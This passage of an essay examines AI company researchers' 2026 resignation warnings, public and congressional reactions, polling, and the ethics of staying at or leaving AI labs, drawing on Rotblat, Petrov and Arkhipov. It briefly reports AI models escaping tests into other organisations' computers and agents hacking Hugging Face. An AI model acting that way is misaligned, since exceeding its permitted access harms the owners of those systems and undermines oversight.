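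The other comparison is a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, puts the number above 1,300.) Together, the signatories had far more authority than Coxon, and they made a specific request. Yet Lichtenberg found that politicians from both parties reacted faster to Coxon than they had to the letter or to any earlier departure.

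### What followed Coxon's post

The clearest effect was on Coxon's colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted a thread in response, and a third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". They were answering Coxon directly, so he clearly prompted them to speak when they did. It is harder to say how much of his audience he owed to them. A resigning employee is easy to dismiss as disgruntled, but Hubinger still worked there and gave reporters a number.

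Politicians followed within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up", as BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). The post clearly caused most of this, but some of them were already pursuing AI legislation. Representative Ted Lieu was pushing a bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders had been working on legislation to pause advanced AI.

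The people who controlled the agenda did much less. The House had only four more days in session before the November elections, and its Republican leaders planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centers. Coxon's warning against racing also gave President Trump an occasion to argue for racing. He said he had no worries about extinction but was worried about the country's position if it failed to win the AI race, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), a Chinese news digest.

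It is less clear that Coxon's post affected legislation. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with bringing Cruz together with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. The article came out four days after the post, and senators rarely negotiate a bill from scratch that quickly. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House group had already proposed audits and transparency reports for AI developers in July. Coxon may have sped up a negotiation or made it safer for Cruz to join one, but the dates alone aren't enough to establish either.

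OpenAI backed mandatory national safety rules in the week of the post, possibly before it. According to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI by the end of September, and six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House by mid-October. The only thing linking the dialogue or the accord to Coxon is that they happened afterwards. Both also followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers, which would have alarmed governments even if nobody had resigned.

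Senator Bernie Moreno reacted in the other direction. In early October he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the company's sale of shares (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

### Whether opinion moved

Two polling organisations asked Americans the same question before and after the post. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of adults who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the four days to 20 September. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, according to *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026). A change between two such polls has a margin of about 4 points (3 × √2), so the 3-point rise could be chance.

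The other poll found no rise. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55% in March, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). That increase came before Coxon was publicly known.

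Pollsters have worded questions about AI and extinction so differently that the results can't form a series. In October 2025, 53% of adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to a Yahoo/YouGov survey cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The following summer, only 27% of registered voters thought extinction by AI was likely, according to a poll described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). It would be risky to conclude that fear had halved in eight months. It would be just as risky to see a surge in the 63% of Americans who feared in mid-September that AI could end humanity, reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), or in the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, because "could"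 and "concerned" are easier to agree to than "likely".

Over a longer period there does seem to be a real trend, but only among liberals. The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Earlier YouGov polling also found growing concern during 2025. A warning that raised worry only among liberals might make a law harder to pass, if conservatives came to see AI safety as the other side's issue.

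These polls can't show whether the post had a lasting effect, because the latest came out only three weeks after it. They may also miss an effect on voters' priorities. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that highly. A warning could matter a great deal without changing these people's beliefs, by making them care about the danger when they vote. A pollster would have to repeat the question about priorities to detect that.

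SmarterArticles describes readers who read the news about extinction and, within the hour, asked a chatbot to draft an email. The two are fairly compatible, since giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing about the risk, and someone can use one while wanting stricter rules for the company that makes it. After the post, 55% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be good and 13% that it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that people wanted AI slowed rather than stopped, which is closer to the July letter's request than to Sanders's ban.

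### Why this warning and not the others

Lichtenberg's first explanation is that the public had turned against the industry for other reasons, above all data centers. Data centers were not a political issue when Hinton resigned. By September 2026, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried that they would raise electricity rates, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed having one built locally. In the first quarter of that year, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% opposed and 30% neutral in February and March. Opposition therefore probably grew, though different question wording may explain part of the gap.

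Coxon also had a concrete example in OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The incident was widely known by September, and Forlini thinks it helped people imagine AI out of control.

An angry public may have been necessary for Coxon's success, but it wasn't sufficient, because the July letter came out under the same conditions. The signatories published it within weeks of the hack, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes nationwide protests against data centers that month.

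A less flattering explanation is that people copied each other. In an *information cascade*, each person sees what others have concluded and reasonably gives that more weight than their own judgement. Suppose people decide in turn whether a warning is sound. Each sees what the earlier ones decided and has a private impression that is right 70% of the time. If the first two agree, the third should side with them even if the third's own impression differs, because two impressions outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the third decides as if they were first.

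The first two people are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. The crowd therefore ends up wrong in 9 of every 58 cases, or about 16%. If a hundred people had judged independently and voted, they would almost never have been wrong. In the cascade, the other ninety-eight only repeat what the first two thought, so they add no information.

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related process, the *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can spread a true claim as well as a false one, so Coxon's 150 million views are no reason to believe him over Hinton or to disbelieve him. Hubinger's confirmation is better evidence, because he knew the company from the inside and had formed his own view. But he, Marks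 and Benton work together and have presumably discussed the question for years, so their accounts are weaker evidence than those of three independent witnesses would be.

Small accidents, such as which well-known account shares a post in its first hour, can start a cascade. If Coxon had posted on a day with bigger news, his post might have had a million views, like Sharma's. Chance deserves a lot of weight as an explanation, since journalists looked for reasons only after they knew which post had succeeded.

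The last possibility is that the earlier warnings hadn't failed. The policy analyst Joseph Overton observed that politicians can safely hold only some positions on an issue, and that this range, now called the Overton window, shifts as people repeat ideas that once sounded extreme. Perhaps Hinton, Leike, Sharma and the letter's signatories each made it slightly less embarrassing for a senator to talk about extinction. In the naming experiments by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority seemed to have no effect until it was large enough.

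Attention doesn't seem to have built up steadily, though. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) notes that more than 30,000 people had once signed a call for a pause and that the public then "moved on". The YouGov figures suggest that belief may have kept growing while the conversation faded. If so, Coxon partly benefited from belief that others had built, and people whose own posts got little attention deserve part of the credit for September.

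Nobody can tell these explanations apart from one great success and a few smaller ones. Coxon's date was not chosen at random, unlike the dates of King and colleagues' news articles.

### What uneven reach means for one speaker

According to Lichtenberg's figures, the three resignation posts drew about 107 million views, 93% of them for Coxon's. The average is 36 million, six times what Leike's post got and 36 times what Sharma's got. Someone deciding whether to speak could therefore expect far too much based on the average, or wrongly conclude from a typical case that speaking is pointless.

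The average itself is uncertain, because people remember the warnings that got attention. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's as at least the fifth notable departure or joint statement since 2023. Nobody keeps a list of the engineers who resigned with a long post that a few hundred colleagues read. Suppose one warning reaches 100 million views and every other one reaches 100,000. The average then depends almost entirely on how many warnings there were:

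| Warnings in total | Average views | Views of a typical warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.1 million | 100,000 |
| 50 | 2.1 million | 100,000 |
| 500 | 300,000 | 100,000 |

The single success accounts for more than nine-tenths of the average in the first two rows and two-thirds in the third. The model of safety researchers shows the same pattern, with a tenth of the field doing nearly all the good. But a researcher can learn over several years whether they belong to that tenth, while someone who resigns in protest usually gets one attempt.

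Speakers can somewhat improve the odds that a warning gets noticed by asking colleagues beforehand whether they would publicly confirm its main claims, and by choosing a moment when people are already paying attention. Beyond that, they are mostly guessing. If a warning gets little notice, its author learns almost nothing about whether it was worth making, since most worthwhile warnings would also get little notice.

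Most such posts reach a small audience, and the few that spread account for most of the readers. It therefore makes sense to write every warning as if a hundred million people might see it. An exaggeration or a wrong figure does little harm in a post that few people read, but in one that spreads, it also reaches the opponents who most want to find it.

A post's view count doesn't measure how many people it persuaded. X counts a view whenever the post appears on someone's screen, so the total includes people who scrolled past and counts some people more than once. Lichtenberg mistakenly treats 100 million views as 100 million accounts. Even a reader who is persuaded lowers the risk only by doing something they wouldn't have done otherwise, and there could be very few such readers compared with the number of views.

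### Speaking candidly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) thinks that more people, especially those who work on AI policy, should say what they really believe about the danger "loudly and often". He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. He argues that listeners treat a belief as shameful when the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously when the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious concern. He also suspects that people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that listeners would react badly.

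The reaction to Coxon fits this fairly well. He stated the most extreme version of the worry without apology, and within days senators from both parties were repeating it. A year earlier, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar claim for their own approach in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that open talk of extinction "seems to be paying off more and more" and listed politicians' remarks from the summer of 2025. But such a list leaves out the politicians who listened politely and decided that the speaker was not credible.

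Solender quoted a senior Democrat on a House committee who, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same warning can persuade some listeners and put off others, and only those it persuades are likely to say so in public. Candour also requires speakers to be open about their uncertainty. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should say 10%, as Hubinger did, and his estimate was repeated around the world with the hedge included.

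Critics also suspect the speakers' motives. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report the charge that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful and to attract regulation that would keep out smaller rivals. Coxon is harder to accuse of this than an executive would be, because he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had some financial interest, but calling the company irresponsible was unlikely to raise their value.

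Forlini complains that the post was too vague to act on. Coxon didn't name a project to stop or an executive who should leave, and he didn't propose a law. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to "terrible policy". Another reporter, Ian Krietzberg, observed that Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public.

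Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Coxon, who told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that the race would force companies to cut corners later, so he may have had no incriminating emails to publish. Specific evidence can also be dangerous to release, as in the cases of the unilateralist's curse. Forlini concedes that Coxon's lack of detail may even have helped by making it easier for other researchers to speak up without proof.

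Her argument about remedies is stronger. A person can describe what should happen next without leaking anything. Without such a description, members of Congress first responded by proposing a kill switch, a pause, a ban on superintelligence, a special session and a new committee, and Solender judged that they were only at the "concepts of a plan" stage. The post's vagueness may have helped it spread, since Cruz and Sanders could both agree with it while wanting quite different laws. But six weeks earlier, more than a thousand of Coxon's colleagues had written down a request that the government could have granted. They lacked the audience that he had, which was one of the largest anyone has ever had for a warning about AI.

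## Case reports of people who stayed, left or refused

Coxon had an unusual audience, but scientists and soldiers have faced similar choices since the Second World War, in jobs that could help to cause a disaster or prevent one. Several of them have explained what they did and why.

### Leaving the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, whose talks with colleagues in 1939 had helped to start Britain's atomic bomb project, moved to Los Alamos in early 1944 to work on the American one. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that his one justification for the work was that if Hitler got a bomb, only the threat of another could stop him from using it. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their programme. He left around Christmas, and his colleagues tested the bomb the following July.

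Rotblat's resignation didn't noticeably delay the bomb, since thousands of other people were working on it. It also couldn't persuade his colleagues, because the authorities asked him to keep his reasons secret and he said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, refused to join the project, which made no visible difference to the date of the test.

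The evidence that Rotblat had influence comes from his work over the next fifty years. In 1955 he signed Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's manifesto against nuclear war, and two years later he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss arms control in private. Many people credit these meetings with helping to make possible the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

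But Rotblat might have done all this without resigning. Hans Bethe led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos until the end of the war and later campaigned for the same treaty. Leo Szilard stayed with the project in Chicago, where about 70 scientists signed his petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. He also attended the first Pugwash conference. Leaving gave Rotblat moral authority, but his influence probably came more from his decades of organising.

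Rotblat's essay also describes the people who stayed. Many were curious whether the bomb would work, and some hoped it would end the war with Japan. Rotblat thought most were content to let others decide how to use what they made. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Coxon described something similar in a magazine interview. When he started at OpenAI in 2023, the work felt much like any other mathematical research, and the philosophy and strategy seemed like other people's business.

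### One judgement at the right moment

Two Soviet officers may have made a much larger difference, though neither could have known in advance that his job would require it.

Vasily Arkhipov was near Cuba on 27 October 1962 aboard B-59, a submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. American ships were dropping small explosive charges to make it surface. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. The captain calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer. Other officers on the mission doubted that the captain ever gave the order. In popular versions, all three men had to agree to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. In Arkhipov's own account, from 1997, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft fired past it and the captain could easily have mistaken the warning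 for an attack.

Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a missile warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when satellites reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. A real attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new satellite system, but he later said he was only about half sure. He also thought his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have reported an attack if they had been on duty instead.

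That last belief is about whether someone else would have done the same, which only partly determines how much difference he made. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. Ground radar would soon have shown that nothing was coming.

Even if the Russian diplomats were mostly right, Petrov's effect may have been very large. Suppose there was a 50% chance that another officer would have reported an attack, a 2% chance that the report would have led to war, and a 1% chance that the war would have been an existential catastrophe. On these assumptions, his judgement averted 100 microdooms, far more than most of the career models suggest for several years of safety research.

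Some employees stay at companies they consider dangerous because they hope to be there for a similar moment. They need to estimate its value in advance, when they don't know whether the moment will come. Suppose that 1,000 people hold posts where it could arise and that there is a 10% chance that one of them will ever face it. A careful person would judge correctly 90% of the time and the likely replacement 70% of the time, and one wrong judgement in ten would cause a catastrophe. Then holding the post averts

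1/1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.000002

or 2 microdooms. This is a real reason to stay, but it has to outweigh any harm the person does on all the ordinary days. Junior employees should also lower the estimate, because a company will probably restrict its most alarming information to senior staff.

### Four choices about AI companies

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was joining a company whose technology he thought had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, mostly studying risks from AI. His new job was to help decide what character and principles to give Anthropic's model, Claude.

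Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he didn't think his decision depended on it. He wrote that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation already does, so joining a harmful organisation does harm. But one person's work can have a different effect from the rest of the organisation's. He knew people doing safety work at institutions he trusted less than Anthropic, and he thought they were right to be there. He treated the question of whether such work is morally permissible as separate from whether its effects are good.

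This makes the case for joining depend on what Carlsmith himself would do there, and he described a serious objection to his own role. The greatest danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions will do little to prevent a catastrophe, however well he does it. He thought the work was worth trying anyway, partly because the problem was unprecedented and suited his skills.

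Joe Benton held similar beliefs about the danger and left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he doubted governments would restrain AI companies as long as nobody outside could see what was happening inside them. He was therefore about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the companies' systems. Hubinger, who had been his manager, was also very worried but stayed. They could have agreed about the baseline risk and still chosen differently, since Benton thought he could do more from outside and Hubinger may have had more to contribute from inside.

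Bengio wants many more people to follow Benton. He acknowledges that staff inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, which are real reasons to stay. He says he isn't judging those who do, but he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also has an interest in the answer, because he is recruiting. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safe AI, and his letter says that it and similar organisations need "people like you". He may still be right, since the same researcher may well do more good in a smaller field.

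Shaya Zarkesh reached the most critical conclusion about Anthropic. He joined in October 2024 and rose to lead a team that built tools for the company's researchers. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He credited the company with valuable research and costly safety measures, such as delaying its next big training run. But he thought it had sped up the race by building ever more powerful models and putting pressure on its rivals. He also thought its distrust of those rivals had made cooperation harder.

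Carlsmith and Zarkesh disagree less about what to do than it may seem, because they had different jobs. Tools for researchers speed up nearly everything a company does, so if the company's overall effect is harmful, building them is probably harmful too. Someone who works on how the model should behave can more plausibly do good at a harmful company. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career advice charity, makes a similar distinction. It advises against jobs that mainly make the models more powerful or the company more successful, including jobs in sales and communications, unless the person has great trust in the company's leaders. But it says that protecting powerful models from theft is probably useful at any of these companies.

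### Whose stories we hear

In October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to 不懂经, some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought research on unemployment would go better outside the companies. Many had known about the dangers when they joined, and some had joined because of them. They had since lost trust in the companies and their leaders. One had planned to stop taking part, resign and probably tell people about it, but had no idea what to do after that.

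Other departures had little to do with extinction. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent departures in one week that February, including Zoë Hitzig's. She left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left later in the year and argued that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants.

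These accounts are good evidence of how people reason and what an employee can do. But the magazine interviewed only people who had left, so its interviews can't show how many of those who stayed still trust their employers. The accounts also leave out the most useful work insiders do, because researchers who persuade a company to delay a dangerous release usually can't tell a journalist about it, while those who fail and resign often can. Such collections are therefore likely to make staying look less effective than it is.

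Success stories are just as selective. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page that encourages people to book career advice, mentions "dozens of examples" of current and former employees who used their influence. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. OpenAI staff who raised concerns about its political activities got clarifications and commitments. If 10,000 people have worked at these companies and 50 of them have stories like these, a randomly chosen employee has a 1-in-200 chance of being one of the 50, but someone who reads only about those 50 will expect much better odds.

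The selection effect is even stronger for Petrov. If the satellites had worked properly that night, nobody would remember him, even though he would have been just as careful. We don't know which other officers would have made the same decision and which would have made the wrong one.

Even a complete list of careers wouldn't tell us who would have taken each person's place.

### Would somebody else have done the work?

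Like Glover's weapons scientist, applicants to AI companies can say that someone else would take the job if they didn't. 80,000 Hours replies that companies usually offer the job to the person they expect to do it best, and a better worker does more harm if the work is harmful.

This shows that a person's effect isn't zero, but it may still be small. If the next candidate would do 95% as much, the person who takes the job adds only 5%. The guide's more important reply is that high salaries and rapid hiring suggest the companies can't find enough talented people, in which case one more recruit increases the total amount of work.

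Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies that hire "from the same small pool of researchers". Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines, a start-up she had co-founded. Within days, it was reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines in a year.

When few people are qualified for a job, a company may easily replace someone even though the industry as a whole can't. If you turn down a job at OpenAI, it might hire a researcher from Anthropic, which might then hire one from Google. OpenAI would have filled the job, but the industry would still be one researcher short unless somebody new entered the field.

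Economists can estimate how much of the gap newcomers would fill from two numbers. Let s be the percentage by which the supply of qualified workers grows when pay rises by 1%, and d the percentage by which companies reduce hiring. If one person withdraws, pay rises slightly, which draws in some newcomers and makes companies hire a little less. The share of the lost work that newcomers replace is

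s / (s + d)

If s is 0.5 and d is 1, newcomers replace a third of the work, and the industry loses the other two-thirds. For others to have done 70% of a safety researcher's work, as Hazem guessed, s would have to be more than twice d. That is plausible over ten years, because universities have time to train more people, but much less plausible over one year for a skill that only a few hundred people have.

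80,000 Hours also ran three surveys of people it regards as experts, including one on whether people who want to reduce AI risk should consider jobs that make AI more powerful. One respondent thought the harm would be small because about 6,000 authors had contributed to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would add only 1/6,000 to the field. The respondent also thought the experience could be valuable for later safety work. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people could use it to justify unethical acts, but doesn't rule it out.

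However, 1/6,000 of a very large harm is not obviously small. If the field's work raised the risk of catastrophe by six percentage points, an average author's share would be 10 microdooms. Conference authors are also the wrong group to count, because most of them have never trained one of the largest models. A survey like this can collect arguments from well-informed people, but their opinions don't measure how easily companies can replace any one person.

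The guide concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. This goes too far, because the same job can be helpful or harmful depending on what a replacement would do. Suppose an engineer would make a company's model follow instructions more reliably. If nobody else would do any of this work, the engineer would avert 4 microdooms by making the model safer but add 6 by making it easier to sell, which speeds up the race. The likely replacement cares less about safety and would do only 40% of the safety work, so hiring the engineer instead averts an extra 2.4 microdooms. Whether hiring the engineer reduces risk overall then depends on how much of the accelerating work would have happened anyway.

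| Share of accelerating work that others would have done | Microdooms added by speeding up the race | Microdooms averted by extra safety | Overall effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 higher |
| 30% | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 higher |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 | no change |
| 90% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 lower |

If others would have done the same share of both kinds of work, the job would still be harmful, because both effects would shrink in proportion. If that share were 90%, the engineer would add 0.6 microdooms and avert 0.4. So the argument that "someone else would do it anyway" can only make a harmful job less harmful. To conclude that the job is beneficial, the engineer also has to believe that a replacement would do less of the good part. According to Benton, many safety researchers at AI companies believe this and fear that "less conscientious people" would take their place.

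The engineer should also compare the job with other jobs. If a post at an independent laboratory would avert 3.9 microdooms, as in the earlier example of someone who changes fields, then the engineer's job is a poor choice even on the figures in the last row of the table. Carlsmith thought that if he ever left Anthropic, it would most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere, rather than because his work there was wrong.

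80,000 Hours also notes that under common-sense morality, people shouldn't do harmful work themselves even if it would get done without them, which is again the argument from complicity.

### What distorts people's judgement

In the table, an engineer who wants the job only has to believe that the share is 70% instead of 50%. Such a guess is hard to check, so an honest person can reach the convenient answer without noticing.

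Money is the most obvious influence. Employees who help decide whether a model is safe to release may lose money on their shares if they recommend a delay. Most engineers' opinions hardly affect the share price, so for them the stronger pressure comes from shares they will receive only if they stay. 80,000 Hours warns that such "golden handcuffs" make it hard for some people to leave as soon as they think they should. Coxon resisted the pressure and gave up his Anthropic shares, but we can't tell how many other researchers put off leaving until they had received theirs.

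When a reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares, he agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept them for now, partly to give money away and partly for his and his family's security, and to reconsider later. Refusing shares would remove only part of the pressure, since people can also fear losing a good salary. If employees who worry about safety gave up their shares while everyone else kept them, the company's safety jobs would also become less attractive.

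Colleagues may be a stronger influence than money. Companies select employees who believe in their plans, and 80,000 Hours warns that even honest managers will therefore give applicants a one-sided picture. In IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), Zarkesh recalls calling Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there. He says it is hard to recognise a bias when all the intelligent, well-meaning people around you share it. He had begun to doubt the company before he left, but he saw only afterwards how much of his thinking had been motivated reasoning.

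People who love their work may dismiss its risks without any encouragement from colleagues. Bengio had no employer's position to defend, but he writes that for a long time he couldn't face the thought that his research might do harm, so he told himself that the danger was remote and that others would deal with it in time. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out and he saw that the technology had advanced much further than he had assumed.

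Confidentiality makes such errors harder for outsiders to correct. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. An applicant who heard no complaints from former employees could have wrongly concluded that they had none. Legitimate secrets cause a milder version of the problem, because employees can't show an outside adviser the evidence that worries or reassures them.

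The belief that one's own side must stay ahead is especially hard to correct, and Zarkesh describes how it developed at Anthropic. If you think your company is more responsible than its rivals, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and any safety measure that might make it fall behind looks dangerous. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that made AI more powerful. It then decided to stay close to the most advanced models without speeding up progress, and eventually came to see faster progress as desirable. It also dropped a promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

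Zarkesh adds that this gives people a reason to think badly of their competitors. The more trustworthy OpenAI seems, the harder it is for Anthropic's staff to justify racing against it. Carlsmith's argument is vulnerable to this problem. He thought the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway, and he believed some rivals would press ahead whatever Anthropic did. If Anthropic's employees have a motive to believe this about their rivals, they should check it with people who don't have that motive.

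But a convenient belief can still be true. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and IT之家 reports that Zarkesh himself accepts there are historical reasons for the distrust. He also says his conversations since leaving have made him more certain he was right to go. People who have given up a good job also have reasons to believe the sacrifice was necessary, so we should treat their accounts as carefully as those of people who stayed.

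### Precautions

Rotblat's case suggests writing down the main reason for taking a job and what would make that reason stop applying. His reason was the danger of a German bomb, so he knew to leave when that danger disappeared. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason but found new reasons to stay. Similarly, a researcher who joins a company because it is more careful than its rivals could decide in advance which broken promise, or which release after a failed test, would show that the company was no longer more careful.

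Carlsmith said he would count it as a strong reason to leave Anthropic if he couldn't do the public writing he wanted to do. Before he started, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval for what he wrote about his work there, but could write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He also promised more generally to admit it and leave if the job turned out to be a mistake. That promise is much weaker than the first, fairly specific condition, because it relies on his own judgement, which the job might distort.

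Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, which shows that a condition is weak if people can revise it when it becomes inconvenient. An employee who sets conditions for leaving can make them harder to revise by giving a copy to a friend outside the industry and agreeing to explain any change before making it. The conditions should also be about things the employee can observe. "I will leave if the company releases a model that our own team has judged unsafe" is harder to reinterpret than "I will leave if the company becomes reckless".

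Being able to afford to leave is just as important. Carlsmith intended to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic and see its shares fall. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice and recommends having close friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. It also tells employees to watch for changes in their jobs, because it has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try other work instead. Someone who accepted a job from the last row of the table could find a year later that they were mostly doing the accelerating part.

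Outside advice helps only if the advisers don't all have the same blind spots. A researcher who consults only friends in the AI safety movement may replace the company's assumptions with the movement's. A better group would include someone who has left the company, someone who has stayed and someone from a competitor. In the three months after he resigned, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with journalists, employees of other AI companies and people who work on AI safety. He now urges his former colleagues to talk to people outside Anthropic, and most of them could do so before deciding whether to leave.
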